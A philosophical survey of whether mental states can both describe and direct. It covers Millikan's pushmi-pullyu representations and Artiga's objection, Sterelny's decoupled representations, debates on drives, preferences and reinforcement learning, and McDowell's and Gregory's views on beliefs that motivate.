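If thought contains states that both describe and direct, speech should be able to pass them on. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is reporting a custom and telling the child to follow it. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" is meant to give a soldier an intention directly, without first giving the soldier a desire from which to reason. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence ends the meeting and leads everyone to expect it to end. Millikan thinks the sentence has a truth condition for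 each of these functions, which explains why it seems both true and false if the members ignore it and debate three more motions. The chair had the power to adjourn the meeting, but the proceedings did not stop. She is more hesitant about words such as "rude", which may both describe behaviour and produce an attitude toward it.

### Artiga's objection

With so many examples, it is fair to ask whether anything fails to be a pushmi-pullyu representation. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that on Millikan's theory nothing does. Teleosemantics is the name for theories that explain what a representation means by the functions of the systems that produce and use it. In outline, the argument is:

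Every representation stands between a system that produces it and a system that uses it.

Some condition must hold for the user to do its job in the normal way, so every representation describes that condition.

Every representation is supposed to make its user do something, so every representation directs that effect.

So every representation both describes and directs.

The premises come from the theory's account of what a representation is, so the conclusion holds necessarily. Millikan cannot accept it, because it would leave no purely indicative beliefs and no purely imperative desires. Artiga adds that it removes the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations. They were supposed to help explain where pure imperatives came from, which they cannot do if pure imperatives are impossible. One could instead say that simple states only describe. For example, red-backed salamanders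 look for food less when they smell chemicals that snakes usually give off. On this simpler account, a state inside the salamander represents that a predator is around, and the drop in foraging is just an effect of that state.

The most natural reply is that only a state tied closely to a response has imperative content. What Sterelny calls decoupled representations would then be purely indicative. Some of what Papineau and Millikan have written suggests this. The number of responses a state can produce does not determine how closely it is tied to them, since a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on only if it is hungry still responds automatically.

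Artiga answers by imagining beavers that react to a tail slap in many ways. Some hide, some run, some attack the predator, some protect the burrow, and some stop and think. The slap can still mean danger, because danger is what made all these reactions useful. But we can say this only if we have a definite set of reactions in mind, since otherwise nothing would settle which condition made them useful. The slap is therefore supposed to produce a reaction from that set, and Artiga takes this to be enough for imperative content.

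That last step seems too quick. On Millikan's definition, an imperative representation must guide its user to bring about what it represents, so having the function of producing effects is not enough. A slap that might lead to hiding, fighting or reflection does not specify which of these to do, and the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet specifies even less. Artiga allows that the imperative content of a decoupled state may be less definite, but it is doubtful that an instruction to do something or other from an open-ended range is an instruction at all. If it is, real beliefs come closer to being purely indicative as their uses multiply, but never become so.

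Desires are harder for the theory to explain. Artiga points out that when a state is supposed to produce an effect, its user can produce that effect only if some condition holds, and the theory then counts the state as describing that condition. The desire to stay dry, for example, might describe the world as containing some way of staying dry. Restricting imperative content to tightly coupled states does not help, because flexible desires need imperative content too. A defender could reasonably reply that the condition is too general to count as a description, but that would be an addition to the theory.

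Artiga thinks the theory could reserve double content for basic representations only if some objective feature separated them from other representations and also explained why their contents differ. Abstractness, for example, does not explain the difference. Sophistication can't be the feature either, since Millikan finds pushmi-pullyu representations in adult human speech and planning.

A reply published in 2020 accepts that Millikan's teleosemantics may have no room for pushmi-pullyu representations alongside pure beliefs and desires, but argues that the fault would then lie with her theory of content. These representations are meant to explain how organisms fit their behaviour to changes around them without making inferences, and this reason for believing in them doesn't depend on any particular theory of content. But the reply also gives up much of Millikan's view. It finds a clear role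 for such states only in primitive organisms, and little or none in the signals of more complex animals, in perceived affordances, or in human thought and language. It concludes that they are borderline cases of representation at best, because they take so little part in inference. Undivided states would still come first on this account, but they would be less like beliefs and desires than Millikan supposed.

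### Facts with no use yet

Millikan earlier wrote only that many animals may have nothing but undivided representations. In a 2025 blog post, *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she went further and proposed that humans were perhaps the first to have purely indicative (in her term, "declarative") thought. She suggests that mice never perceive or learn *that* anything is the case, but only learn *how* to do things, guided by past experience and by the affordances they perceive. People also act this way. Someone can walk downstairs, cross the kitchen and open the refrigerator by letting perception guide each movement, and a chimpanzee living in the house could get a snack in exactly the same way.

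She takes her evidence from Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who spent three years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Terrace first reported success, but changed his mind after reviewing his own films and those of other researchers. In a 2019 book, which Millikan quotes, he concludes that chimpanzees use signs only as imperatives, to obtain rewards, and that they fail to learn language "because they can't learn the declarative function of words". Children, by contrast, spontaneously tell people about things that interest them.

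Terrace's conclusion is about what apes communicate, and it does not establish what they think. An ape might know that there is fruit behind the shed and see no point in mentioning it. Terrace's own explanation favours this possibility. He traces the difference to the social and cooperative nature of humans, who like to share information, and an animal without that inclination could still have information to share. By Millikan's 1995 argument, the absence of declarative signs also cannot mean that apes think in pure imperatives, because an animal could not use purely imperative states without information to combine them with. If she is right about apes, their thoughts must describe and direct at the same time.

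Millikan looks for a deeper explanation than Terrace's. She suggests that at some point humans began to investigate how the environment works apart from anything they wanted to do with it, collecting "dead facts" with no known practical use, much as people keep things in the attic in case a use turns up. So she thinks the indicative mood may have entered human thought before it entered language. She calls this hypothesis "temptingly dramatic". Apart from Terrace's work, she supports it mainly with the size and folding of the human cortex, which could have many other explanations.

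Springle, in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, doubts that an interest in dead facts marks the boundary. Other animals explore new places and learn about things that they may never need, as Millikan also notes. And facts with no practical use outside inquiry are useful within it, as when a measurement settles an argument between two astronomers. The first point is more damaging, because on Millikan's view most animals should not have information that they picked up before they had any use for it. Experiments can test whether rats store information in this way.

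Springle thinks the difference lies in what people do together. Humans ask one another for reasons and hold one another to what they say, and Springle suggests that purely indicative thought developed alongside these practices. This could be consistent with Millikan's suggestion that thought came before language, if the practices began in rudimentary form before full language. On this account, separating facts from goals would depend partly on having other people who can object when one gets the facts wrong.

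Springle also reports that Millikan's earlier essay *Styles of Rationality* (2006) rejects Aristotle's comparison of practical reasoning to a proof, and compares it instead to searching for a proof, by trial and error in the head rather than in action. People can do this with facts far beyond what they perceive, by noticing when their thoughts contradict each other. Millikan speculates that some animals do a simpler version within perception itself. An animal that looks over a gap from several positions before it jumps might be trying out possible jumps. If so, it is working out how to reach its goal with perceptions that both describe the gap and direct the jump. This is consistent with the priority argument, whose claim is that separate states require practical inference, not that all practical reasoning requires separate states.

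## Sterelny's view: beliefs evolved by coming free of particular responses

Millikan's argument explains why undivided states would have come first, but not why any animal would evolve past them. A chick that runs to its mother's call gets fed without separate beliefs and desires. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny proposed that much of the pressure came from other living things, which hide, disguise themselves and give false signals, so an animal with one fixed response to one sign is easy to fool. He gives belief and desire separate histories. He thinks states much like beliefs did evolve, but he doubts that even the human brain contains states that match the preferences people ascribe to one another.

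### From one cue to many uses

Sterelny starts from Peter Godfrey-Smith's thesis that the function of cognition is to help an animal deal with a world that varies in ways that matter to it. The simplest arrangement Sterelny describes is a detection system, which links a single cue to a single response. His example, as Spurrett (2015) recounts it in *The Natural History of Desire*, is a cockroach that runs when its hair cells register a gust of air, which often enough comes from a predator about to strike. Spurrett is unsure whether any real animal has a system this simple, but thinks the idealisation is useful for working out when a more complicated one would benefit an animal.

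A detection system takes few resources to build and run, and it works well where the cue reliably accompanies the thing that matters. Sterelny calls such an environment transparent. In a translucent environment the cue is less reliable, because different things can give off the same cue and the same thing can give off different ones. For example, moths that fly toward any light end up in candle flames, though candles aren't designed to attract them. An environment is hostile when other organisms cause the mismatch and gain from it. Some fireflies find mates by flying toward the flashes of their own species, and predators copy the flashes to lure and eat them. Ants attack intruders that lack the right chemical signals, so parasitic beetles mimic those signals, along with the gestures that get ants to give them food.

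Sterelny uses hostility to answer a popular argument of the 1990s, made by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Andy Clark, that intelligent behaviour usually needs no internal model of the world. In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* (2001), he replies that such arguments rely on examples of behaviour toward inanimate things. A robot can steer round a boulder by reacting to whatever its sensors pick up, because the boulder does not disguise itself as predators and prey can. He calls competition and predation the key driver of the shift from detecting the world to representing it. Deception may not be the only driver, though. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, argues that deciding with representations can sometimes be more efficient than reflex, which would be an advantage even without deception.

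An animal can protect itself from misleading cues by using more cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers that can look very like the warblers' own. Whether a warbler rejects an egg depends on the egg's size, colour and shape, on when it appeared, and on whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. The warbler may still detect a cuckoo's egg that matches its own perfectly in colour if the egg appears too early. But however much evidence the warbler uses, it bears only on whether to throw out the egg.

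Animals can also improve in how they respond. Response breadth is the range of different behaviours that one representation can help to guide. An animal that has registered a predator might flee, approach it, or keep feeding while watching more closely, depending partly on its own condition. This breadth is useful when the best response to a predator varies and the animal can detect some of the factors it depends on.

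Sterelny calls a state a decoupled representation when many sources of information feed it and many behaviours draw on it. Such states track the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". He thinks they deserve to be called belief-like, at least in humans. A lineage won't necessarily evolve them, because each addition along the way takes resources to build and run, and selection favours it only if the benefit of better-chosen behaviour outweighs the resources used.

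Sterelny also describes decoupled representation as "nothing but very broad-banded response", which makes decoupling a matter of degree. *Decoupled Representation* doubts that decoupling and breadth of response are the same. An animal could have a dozen behaviours, each triggered by its own immediate stimulus, and so respond broadly with nothing decoupled. Another animal could consult a long-term memory only to decide whether to stay or go, and that memory would be fairly belief-like even though it led to just two behaviours. The post suggests that decoupling and breadth tend to occur together because an animal with many options benefits from general information, which seems a better way to put it.

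Sterelny also argues that a mechanism that only triggers escape can be wrong often if its mistakes do little harm. A cockroach that bolts from a harmless draught loses a moment, whereas one that ignores a toad may lose its life, so selection can favour a jumpy cockroach over a more accurate one. But when a representation guides many activities, mistakes in either direction can be harmful, so selection should favour accuracy. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (2017) objects that the claim about escape, stated generally, commits the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how common the danger is.

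Some invented figures show the difference this makes. Suppose that missing a toad is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. A jumpy cockroach misses 5 per cent of toads and bolts from 10 per cent of harmless draughts, while a calm one misses 10 per cent of toads and bolts from 5 per cent of draughts. If toads cause a proportion *p* of all gusts, then being jumpy prevents, on average, 0.05 × 100 × *p* of harm per gust and adds 0.05 × (1 − *p*). The jumpy cockroach therefore does better only if 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that toads must cause more than one gust in 101. Where toads are rarer, the calm cockroach does better, even though a miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. The 2017 paper is more favourable to Sterelny's claim about accuracy in decoupled states, which it finds defensible given a suitable evolutionary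 model and a suitable measure of reliability.

### The ant and the oleic acid

Sterelny's example of a simple detection system is the ant that carries anything smelling of oleic acid out of its nest. Browne calls this a "direct, hardwired response" in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a review of the book. The example comes from experiments on the southern harvester ant in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants* (1958). Wilson, Durlach and Roth daubed squares of filter paper with an extract of dead workers and put them near the nest entrance among untreated squares. In three trials, the first workers to meet the treated squares carried them straight to the refuse piles. Workers did the same with treated seeds, although they normally ignore or store seeds.

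The ants even carried out live nestmates that had been daubed. A daubed worker would let the others take her to the refuse pile, then get up, walk home, and be carried out again, over and over for an hour or two. When the researchers soaked corpses in acetone for at least a week to remove the chemicals, workers instead licked and chewed them, and carried one into the nest. When the researchers daubed one of these corpses with extract, the ants that had been licking it took it to the refuse pile. Of the common decay products and related chemicals the researchers tried, only oleic acid had this effect, and they reported that it did so "invariably".

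The ants' response to oleic acid is less fixed than the example needs. Philosophers like the case because the ant seems to have no idea of death that a walking, struggling nestmate could contradict. Gordon (1983), in *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, repeated the paper experiment with four colonies of the same species. In each of 22 trials, she put out five pieces of paper treated with oleic acid and five untreated ones, and watched for an hour. The ants took only 45 per cent of the treated papers to the refuse pile. They took 49 per cent into the nest, as they would food, and left the rest.

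Where the ants took the treated papers depended on what the colony was doing. In 16 of the trials, Gordon counted the ants doing each of five kinds of activity above ground. The ants usually took the papers to the refuse pile when many were working on it or maintaining the nest, and into the nest when many were feeding or standing in groups grooming. One colony spent much of six weeks rebuilding after a tunnel collapsed, and it took most of its papers to the refuse pile. Gordon suggests that Wilson and his colleagues may have happened to study a similarly occupied colony. She also had little success with live ants. Nestmates carried out two of the 15 workers that she chilled and then daubed. The other 13 revived and, after nestmates inspected them, went back to grooming or into the nest.

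So oleic acid does not have one effect on a colony. Gordon did not follow individual ants, so it is harder to tell whether it has one effect on each ant. Her explanation is that when most ants outside are cleaning, a cleaner will probably find the paper first and treat it as refuse, and when most are feeding, a forager will probably find it and treat it as food. She has no explanation for the ants that were grooming. If ants of different ages or sizes specialise in different tasks, each ant could still have a single fixed response. But if the same ant treats the smell as refuse while cleaning and as food while foraging, then even the standard example of tight coupling has some response breadth.

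A defender of tight coupling might still say that such an ant has two cues, "oleic acid while cleaning" and "oleic acid while foraging", each with one response. Sterelny's critics noticed that the same argument can be used against his own example of a flexible animal.

### A near eagle and a far one

A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight, or just become more alert. Sterelny offers this as a case of response breadth, in which one representation can lead to several responses. *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau, 2004) reports that a footnote in Sterelny's book credits Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith with raising a difficulty. The monkey may instead have three more specific representations, of an eagle about to strike, an eagle at middle distance and an eagle far away, each tied to one response. In that case the monkey perceives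 more than the cockroach does, but its information is just as closely tied to its behaviour.

Sterelny answers that at least the representation of an eagle as such is not tied to a single response. Papineau accepts this but thinks it makes decoupling too fragile, since it disappears as soon as the representation is combined with information about where the eagle is. He proposes instead that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivational states. By a motivational state he means any state whose function is to produce a definite effect, such as getting food or warmth. An animal that recognises a fruit tree will shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. More information about the tree's size or distance does not settle which it will do, because that depends on the animal's motivational state.

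The test fits the belief-desire model much better than a count of responses does. The woman's belief about the umbrella also guides different actions when she wants different things. Papineau says that belief-like states have no effects "to call their own", and that their job is to provide information about how to achieve the aim of whichever motivation is active. He points out that an animal that learns only links between stimuli and responses can learn to do one thing on seeing a distant fruit tree and another on seeing a near one. It would have some response breadth in Sterelny's sense, but its representations would not be decoupled in Papineau's, because it would do these things whether or not it was hungry.

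The two tests also suggest different evolutionary histories. Sterelny conjectures that truly decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's minds. Papineau expects them to be far more common, since any animal that uses one sighting of a tree for two needs will have them. But he warns against assuming that an animal does this just because it uses trees for both shade and fruit. It might go under the branches when it sees the shadow, and separately climb when it sees the fruit, without any representation of the tree that serves both needs.

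Frogs seem to be built like this. A frog uses one kind of visual information to snap at prey, another to steer round obstacles, and a third to jump away from looming objects. Lesions reveal this separation, which would not be apparent from watching the frog, because damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. A frog may therefore do many things with its eyes without having any visual state that is available for more than one purpose.

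The undivided picture is harder to defend for the vervet than for the eagle. A defender could make the same move and say that the animal under the tree has two states, "tree while hot" and "tree while hungry", but hunger is not a fact about the tree, whereas nearness is a fact about the eagle that a finer perception could include. A better worry is that Papineau's test is easy to pass. An animal that ran on a fixed table pairing "tree" and "hot" with sheltering, and "tree" and "hungry" with climbing, would have information separate from motivation without working anything out. Gordon's ants might pass too. If a single ant does switch between treating oleic acid as refuse and as food, and if its readiness to clean or to forage counts as a motivational state, then its detection of the acid is decoupled by Papineau's definition.

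Papineau would probably accept some of this. He thinks most animals perceive present facts separately from their motivation, but hold their knowledge of what causes what as dispositions to act. A rat's information that pressing a lever brings food may just be its tendency to press the lever when hungry. Such an animal has half of what the simple pattern of practical inference requires. It can register that this is a tree independently of what it wants, but it has no separate conditional belief that climbing would bring it fruit.

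Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, criticizes Sterelny more broadly, arguing that decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it does not capture what is distinctive of belief. He also argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. This second claim supports the first, because if nearly every animal has decoupled representations, having them can hardly distinguish animals with beliefs from those without.

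A simple mechanism can produce response breadth, as it does in giant sea slugs. They eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other slugs' eggs, but they do not eat their own eggs while laying them, because a hormone released during laying stops the mouth from moving. The slug therefore responds in two ways to food in front of it, and we can explain this without supposing that it has beliefs about its offspring.

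Walmsley's (2022) thesis defends Sterelny against Christensen and against Akins and Pollon, who object that detection systems are too simple to explain even much basic behaviour. Walmsley concludes that the account needs no major revision, but accepts that it has little detail about how simple control shades into complex control, and that it separates input from output too sharply, because much behaviour involves continuous adjustment. This is a fair defence of the stages as a rough sequence, but it gives less support to the claim that the last stage is belief. Breadth alone seems too weak a condition for belief. A more plausible account would also require that the state can outlast the cue that produced it, as the belief about the umbrella does when the closet is shut.

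### Drives and preferences

Sterelny thinks it is a mistake to expect belief and desire to have evolved together. Papineau's test might suggest that they did, because it counts information as belief-like according to its relation to motivation. But on Sterelny's view, an animal could represent its world richly and still have a simple motivational system, made up of drives in a fixed order. Explaining why beliefs evolved would then not explain why anything like desire did.

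Sterelny describes a drive as a signal that the body has departed from its proper internal balance. Drives often motivate through feeling, as thirst does. A preference, in his account, represents a state of the outside world that the animal aims to bring about. He associates preferences with reasoning from ends to means, and gives bridge and chess as the clearest cases. He asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks when it could simply act on thirst.

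Sterelny argues that most animals would gain little from having preferences, because the conditions that favoured belief are missing inside the body. Unlike a cuckoo, which benefits when a warbler misreads its egg, the kidneys do not benefit when the brain misreads the body's need for water. All the parts of an animal share in its reproductive success, so selection should make the signals between them clearer and more reliable. When those signals are reliable, a built-in ranking of drives can settle most conflicts. Fear might always override hunger, for instance, without the animal representing the value of either safety or food. Sterelny believes that hominids, and perhaps a few other species, did acquire preferences, but that even in humans the change is "very unlikely to be complete". If he is right, the belief-desire model is roughly true of how people store information but much less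 true of what motivates them.

If drives work so well, the evolution of preferences needs explaining. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a companion post to *Decoupled Representation*, describes Sterelny's example of social status among primates. No single sight, sound or sensation is common to all the situations that raise an animal's status, so there is no cue for a drive to respond to. The animal has to track its relations with many others and want something it can identify only by representing those relations.

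Papineau discusses four ways in which Sterelny thinks preferences improve on drives, and does not think that any of them clearly separates the two. One is that preferences can motivate us without an immediate reward in feeling. Drinking when thirsty is pleasant in a way that rereading *Middlemarch* need not be. Papineau doubts that a desire could move anyone if it lost all connection with feeling. He cites a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost normal emotional reactions and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it. But the case shows only that choosing depends on some emotional response. A person who feels good at the thought of rereading a novel must first represent rereading it, which is close to what Sterelny says a preference adds.

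Preferences are also supposed to aim at changes in the outside world, such as a new roof, whereas drives track something internal, such as blood sugar. Papineau replies that the male sex drive aims at fertilising eggs, not at lowering a hormone level, so what a drive is for can differ from what turns it on and off. Anyone who explains purpose by evolutionary history, as Millikan does, should agree. But a drive could have an outside purpose without the animal representing it, just as an eyeblink keeps things out of the eye without representing them.

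His reply about new wants is more damaging. Sterelny holds that preferences let an animal acquire wants it was not born with. But an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark. Passing it will then reward the animal for learning other behaviour, even when no food follows, although the effect wears off if the food never returns. Many birds and mammals show this effect, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. An animal that learns this way can come to value anything it can recognise.

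Sterelny also thinks that wants are ranked differently in the two cases. The strongest drive takes over, whereas preferences can moderate one another. Mating chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries, which suggests that they want to avoid detection as well as to mate. Sparrows that find food at a risky-looking site call others to join them. Papineau sees no reason why simpler animals should let one drive take over unless two drives require incompatible behaviour, in which case one has to win in any system. An animal that can eat and look out for predators at the same time will do both. *Drives and Preferences* is more sympathetic to Sterelny, but also finds "an air of stipulation" in the idea that drives cannot be balanced.

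Papineau concludes that what people want differs only in degree from what gulls want, and that people can value more because they can represent more. On this view, an ape that wants social status needs an unusual ability to represent social relations, but perhaps not an unusual kind of desire. If so, the growth of belief would explain much of what looked like a separate growth of desire.

### Could preference have come first?

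Spurrett disputes the reasoning that led Sterelny to expect few preferences, arguing that honest signals can still be unclear. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The body senses temperature through several kinds of receptor, which are spread unevenly. Receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, but the lips have almost none for cold. No single receptor measures how warm the person is, so the brain has to combine many signals, much as the warbler does with an egg. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) adds that the signals are not always honest, because the genes in one body do not have exactly the same interests and most large animals house other organisms, some of them hostile.

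Even an animal with perfect information about its body would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink, or it can eat, because nearly all food contains water. The options differ in the energy and time they take and the danger they involve. The possible harms also differ greatly in size, since an animal can survive being slightly hungry every day but cannot survive being eaten. Spurrett compares the problem to chess, where players can see the whole board and still find it hard to choose a move. A fixed ranking of drives sometimes works well enough, but it has the same weaknesses as a fixed response to a single cue, including that other animals can exploit it. This argument seems right, and it uses Sterelny's reasoning about belief against his conclusion about desire.

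The preferences that Spurrett thinks would evolve rank the actions available to an animal, given the state it detects in itself and its surroundings. The ranking has to put food, water, rest and safety on one scale, since the animal must trade them off. It does not have to represent a goal, and the animal need not be able to reason about how to reach one, so these preferences are not what Sterelny was looking for.

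Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences of this kind could have evolved before anything like belief. He takes his main evidence from computer science, where programs can learn to choose well by what researchers call model-free reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, the program keeps a score for each action in each situation, and after acting it adjusts the score:

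new score = old score + *s* × (reward received − reward expected)

Here *s* is a fraction that sets the speed of learning. If *s* is one tenth and an action with a score of 4, which is also the expected reward, brings a reward of 10, its score rises to 4.6. After enough trials, the program can come close to the best available policy for some problems, although it has no model of what its actions lead to. It has only cached values, which are scores stored without any record of the outcomes that produced them. Spurrett calls this a kind of existence proof that preferences can be useful without decoupled representations. Like Millikan, he doubts that information about the world could be useful with nothing to direct its use.

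Spurrett is careful to distinguish programs from animals. A program that learns chess, for example, usually receives the exact position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. But real brains seem to learn in a similar way. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that certain dopamine neurons respond to unexpected signs of a coming reward and do not change their activity when an expected reward arrives, as they would if they carried the difference between the two rewards in the formula. Sea slugs can also learn from reward to some extent, and researchers have found no sign that they use stored representations of things no longer in front of them.

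Spurrett's other argument starts from the fact that animals use the same limbs for many purposes. A dog, for example, cannot walk and scratch itself at the same time. So every nervous system needs points at which it selects one of several competing uses of the same muscles. A fixed rule could make the selection, but comparing the values of the options would often work better. In studies of eye movements, researchers found that activity in the brain's maps of possible targets varied with how much reward the animal had learned to expect from each target. Even an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations faces this problem, because one may direct it toward food while another directs it to sit and scratch.

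One objection is that an animal must represent its situation to rank actions according to it, and that this representation would already be a simple belief. Spurrett replies that telling one situation from another is not enough for belief. These discriminations need not last beyond the moment, serve other purposes or enter into any inference, and counting them as beliefs would make the idea of belief trivial. He also claims only that preferences could have come first, not that they did.

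The reply is reasonable, but a similar standard applies to desire. Millikan argued that a representation that only sets a goal is useless to an animal that cannot make practical inferences. Spurrett's preferences are useful without such inferences because they do not set goals. They attach a value to doing something in a given situation. This makes them more like an undivided state with a strength attached than like the woman's desire to stay dry. Spurrett agrees that having preferences is a more modest achievement than having desires. An animal that has learned only that turning left at a certain bush is worth 4.6 will turn left there, but if a fallen tree blocks the path, it cannot work out from that score that the point was to reach water.

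## The view that some beliefs motivate without a separate desire

Spurrett's learning programs act on scores, with no belief about where an action leads. Some moral philosophers hold nearly the opposite view of people, that a person's grasp of a situation can move her to act without an added desire. A woman on her way to a party hears that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company, so she goes to her friend instead. If asked why, she will mention the friend's trouble and probably nothing about herself. Once she saw that this was the thing to do, she doesn't seem to have needed a further desire.

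John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) defends Socrates' idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge. In his example, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, which he compares to a perceptual capacity. What she notices through it is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, her action would not have been kind.

McDowell grants the Humeans, for the sake of argument, that knowing a friend is in trouble moves someone only if she also cares about her friends. But the woman knows other things about her evening, including that the party will be fun, and any of them might engage some concern of hers. Her action depends on her seeing the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. McDowell calls such a fact salient, and describes the state of someone who sees it that way as "essentially practical", because she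 sees the fact as a reason that silences all others. A courageous person in danger, for example, does not count the risk to her life as a reason to run in that situation, not even as one that is outweighed.

Humeans will want to divide this state into knowledge of the facts and a desire. As Law points out, they deny that any cognitive state can move someone by itself, so McDowell gains nothing by speaking of perception instead of belief. McDowell responds by asking which desire they have in mind. Concern for friends is not enough, since the woman might have helped out of concern while thinking she ought to be elsewhere. Her whole conception of how to live might be enough, but McDowell thinks nobody can write such a conception down as a set of rules. Other people can understand it only by understanding how she sees particular cases, so it can't be a separate ingredient that explains why she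 sees them as she does.

Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, replies for the Humeans by comparing a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. Each person's attention is seized by what they see. The hungry person thinks at once of how to pay and grows impatient if the line is slow, just as the kind person thinks of an ambulance and grows impatient if her phone takes a long time to start. Seeing the red fruit strengthens the hungry person's response, and hearing moaning strengthens the kind person's. Everyone explains the hungry person's behaviour by a desire, so explaining the kind person's in the same way is simpler than adding a special capacity. Sinhababu explains the missing rules by saying that people have many moral desires that pull in different directions, and that nobody can write down rules for whom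 they find attractive either.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that kindness involves no desire by appealing to what kindness is like. McDowell could still insist that we cannot say what the kind person desires without relying on her way of seeing things. That may be true of some virtues, but someone who isn't kind seems able to understand the desire "that others not suffer" well enough.

### Besires and two neighbouring claims

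J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a state that is both a belief and a desire. In *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, Edwards (2011) explains why philosophers wanted such a state. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, since people treat them as true or false, but they also seem to motivate. If motivation requires a desire, and no belief is necessarily connected with any desire, it is hard to see how a judgement could both be a belief and motivate. A besire would remove this difficulty. It has to be a single state, because a belief and a desire that usually occur together could still occur apart.

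People who say that beliefs motivate may mean only that a belief reliably produces a desire, as when news of a friend's trouble makes someone want to help. A Humean can accept this, because the belief and the desire are still separate states. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) quotes Smith's remark that Humeans need not deny that having certain beliefs and desires together is "rationally required". Others mean that a desire is a belief of a certain kind. This is a much broader claim than most besire theorists make, because it applies to wanting an umbrella as much as to wanting to do right.

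Someone with a besire would still need practical inference. If the woman's judgement that her friend needs help also moves her to help, she still has to know where the friend lives and how to get there. The besire would replace her desire in the inference, but not her belief about the means.

### The argument from depression

Suppose the woman later becomes severely depressed. She hears that the same friend is in trouble again and seems sincere when she says she ought to go, but she stays in bed. Michael Stocker described such people in 1979, and Smith's argument from depression relies on them. If she is making the same judgement as before, then that judgement and the motivation she has lost cannot have been a single state.

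A besire theorist can answer that the depressed woman no longer makes the same judgement. McDowell models this on Aristotle's account of weakness of will. Someone who fails to do the right thing may in a way perceive what a virtuous person perceives, but a desire to do otherwise clouds her appreciation of it. Depression would cloud the woman's appreciation in a similar way. She still uses the same words, but her friend's trouble no longer stands out for her as it did.

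If the only sign that her judgement has changed is that she stays in bed, no case could count against besires, so the besire theorist needs some other sign. Bromwich's clinical evidence is one, though it shows only that depression often affects judgement. McDowell's idea of silencing suggests another, since we could ask the woman whether she regards her exhaustion as a reason to stay at home. If she does, she sees the situation differently from before. But she might say that it is no reason, that her friend's need is all that matters, and still not move. Such a person seems possible, and she would be a counterexample to the besire theory.

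McDowell protects his view by limiting it to the perception of a fully virtuous person. He grants that other people can act against what they think is the better reason even when nothing clouds their judgement. Few depressed patients will be counterexamples to this narrower claim, but it also doesn't challenge the Humean account of most people's moral judgements. In a note, he considers defining virtue as the sensitivity together with freedom from states that obstruct it. On that definition, the woman's judgement could be intact while her illness blocked its effect.

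The idea of a block also weakens the argument from depression when it is applied to desires. Depressed people often fail to do things they would say they want to do for themselves, such as see a film or finish a book. If depression can stop a desire from moving someone, then their failure to act doesn't show that the desire has gone, and so doesn't show that the judgement remains without it.

### Gregory's theory of desire

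Gregory builds a theory on that distinction between desiring something and being motivated to do it. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he argues that desiring to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it, meaning that something counts in its favour. The reason need not be moral. A person who wants to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* believes that something counts in favour of reading it, perhaps that it would be fun.

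The theory explains why desires respond to evidence. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China decides whether she wants it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Other people's opinions can also change what someone wants. Gregory thought a trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look very dull, but he came to want to see it because reviewers and friends praised it. He uses the example against the view that to desire something is only for it to appear good. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who has been told it is straight, but Gregory's desire changed because of what other people said.

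Gregory argues that a desire can be a belief even if the two have opposite directions of fit, because the state has a different content in each direction. He cites Little's *Virtue as knowledge* (1997) and Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) for this point. The state represents as true that there is reason to read the book, and it represents reading the book as something to make true. It therefore avoids Smith's charge of incoherence, as Holton's example of the belief about racism did. Gregory compares "belief" and "desire" to two names for one penknife, each of which draws attention to a different blade.

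Gregory argues that the desire to eat is a belief, although hunger looks like a desire that no argument produces or removes. He separates the feeling in the abdomen from the desire to eat. People often want dessert when they are no longer hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting food. He says the feeling is not a belief, but people normally believe it is a reason to eat, and that belief is the desire.

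Gregory explains weakness of will by saying that desires can motivate us but don't always do so. Sally, for example, knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but she keeps smoking. Gregory thinks it would be incredible if she said she preferred to smoke. On his view, she wants to stop, but the desire doesn't move her enough. He suggests that desire can fail to motivate just as beer can fail to make people drunk. He says the same of depression, where the depressed woman keeps both the judgement and the desire and loses only the motivation. He and McDowell therefore take opposite approaches to defending the view that some beliefs motivate.

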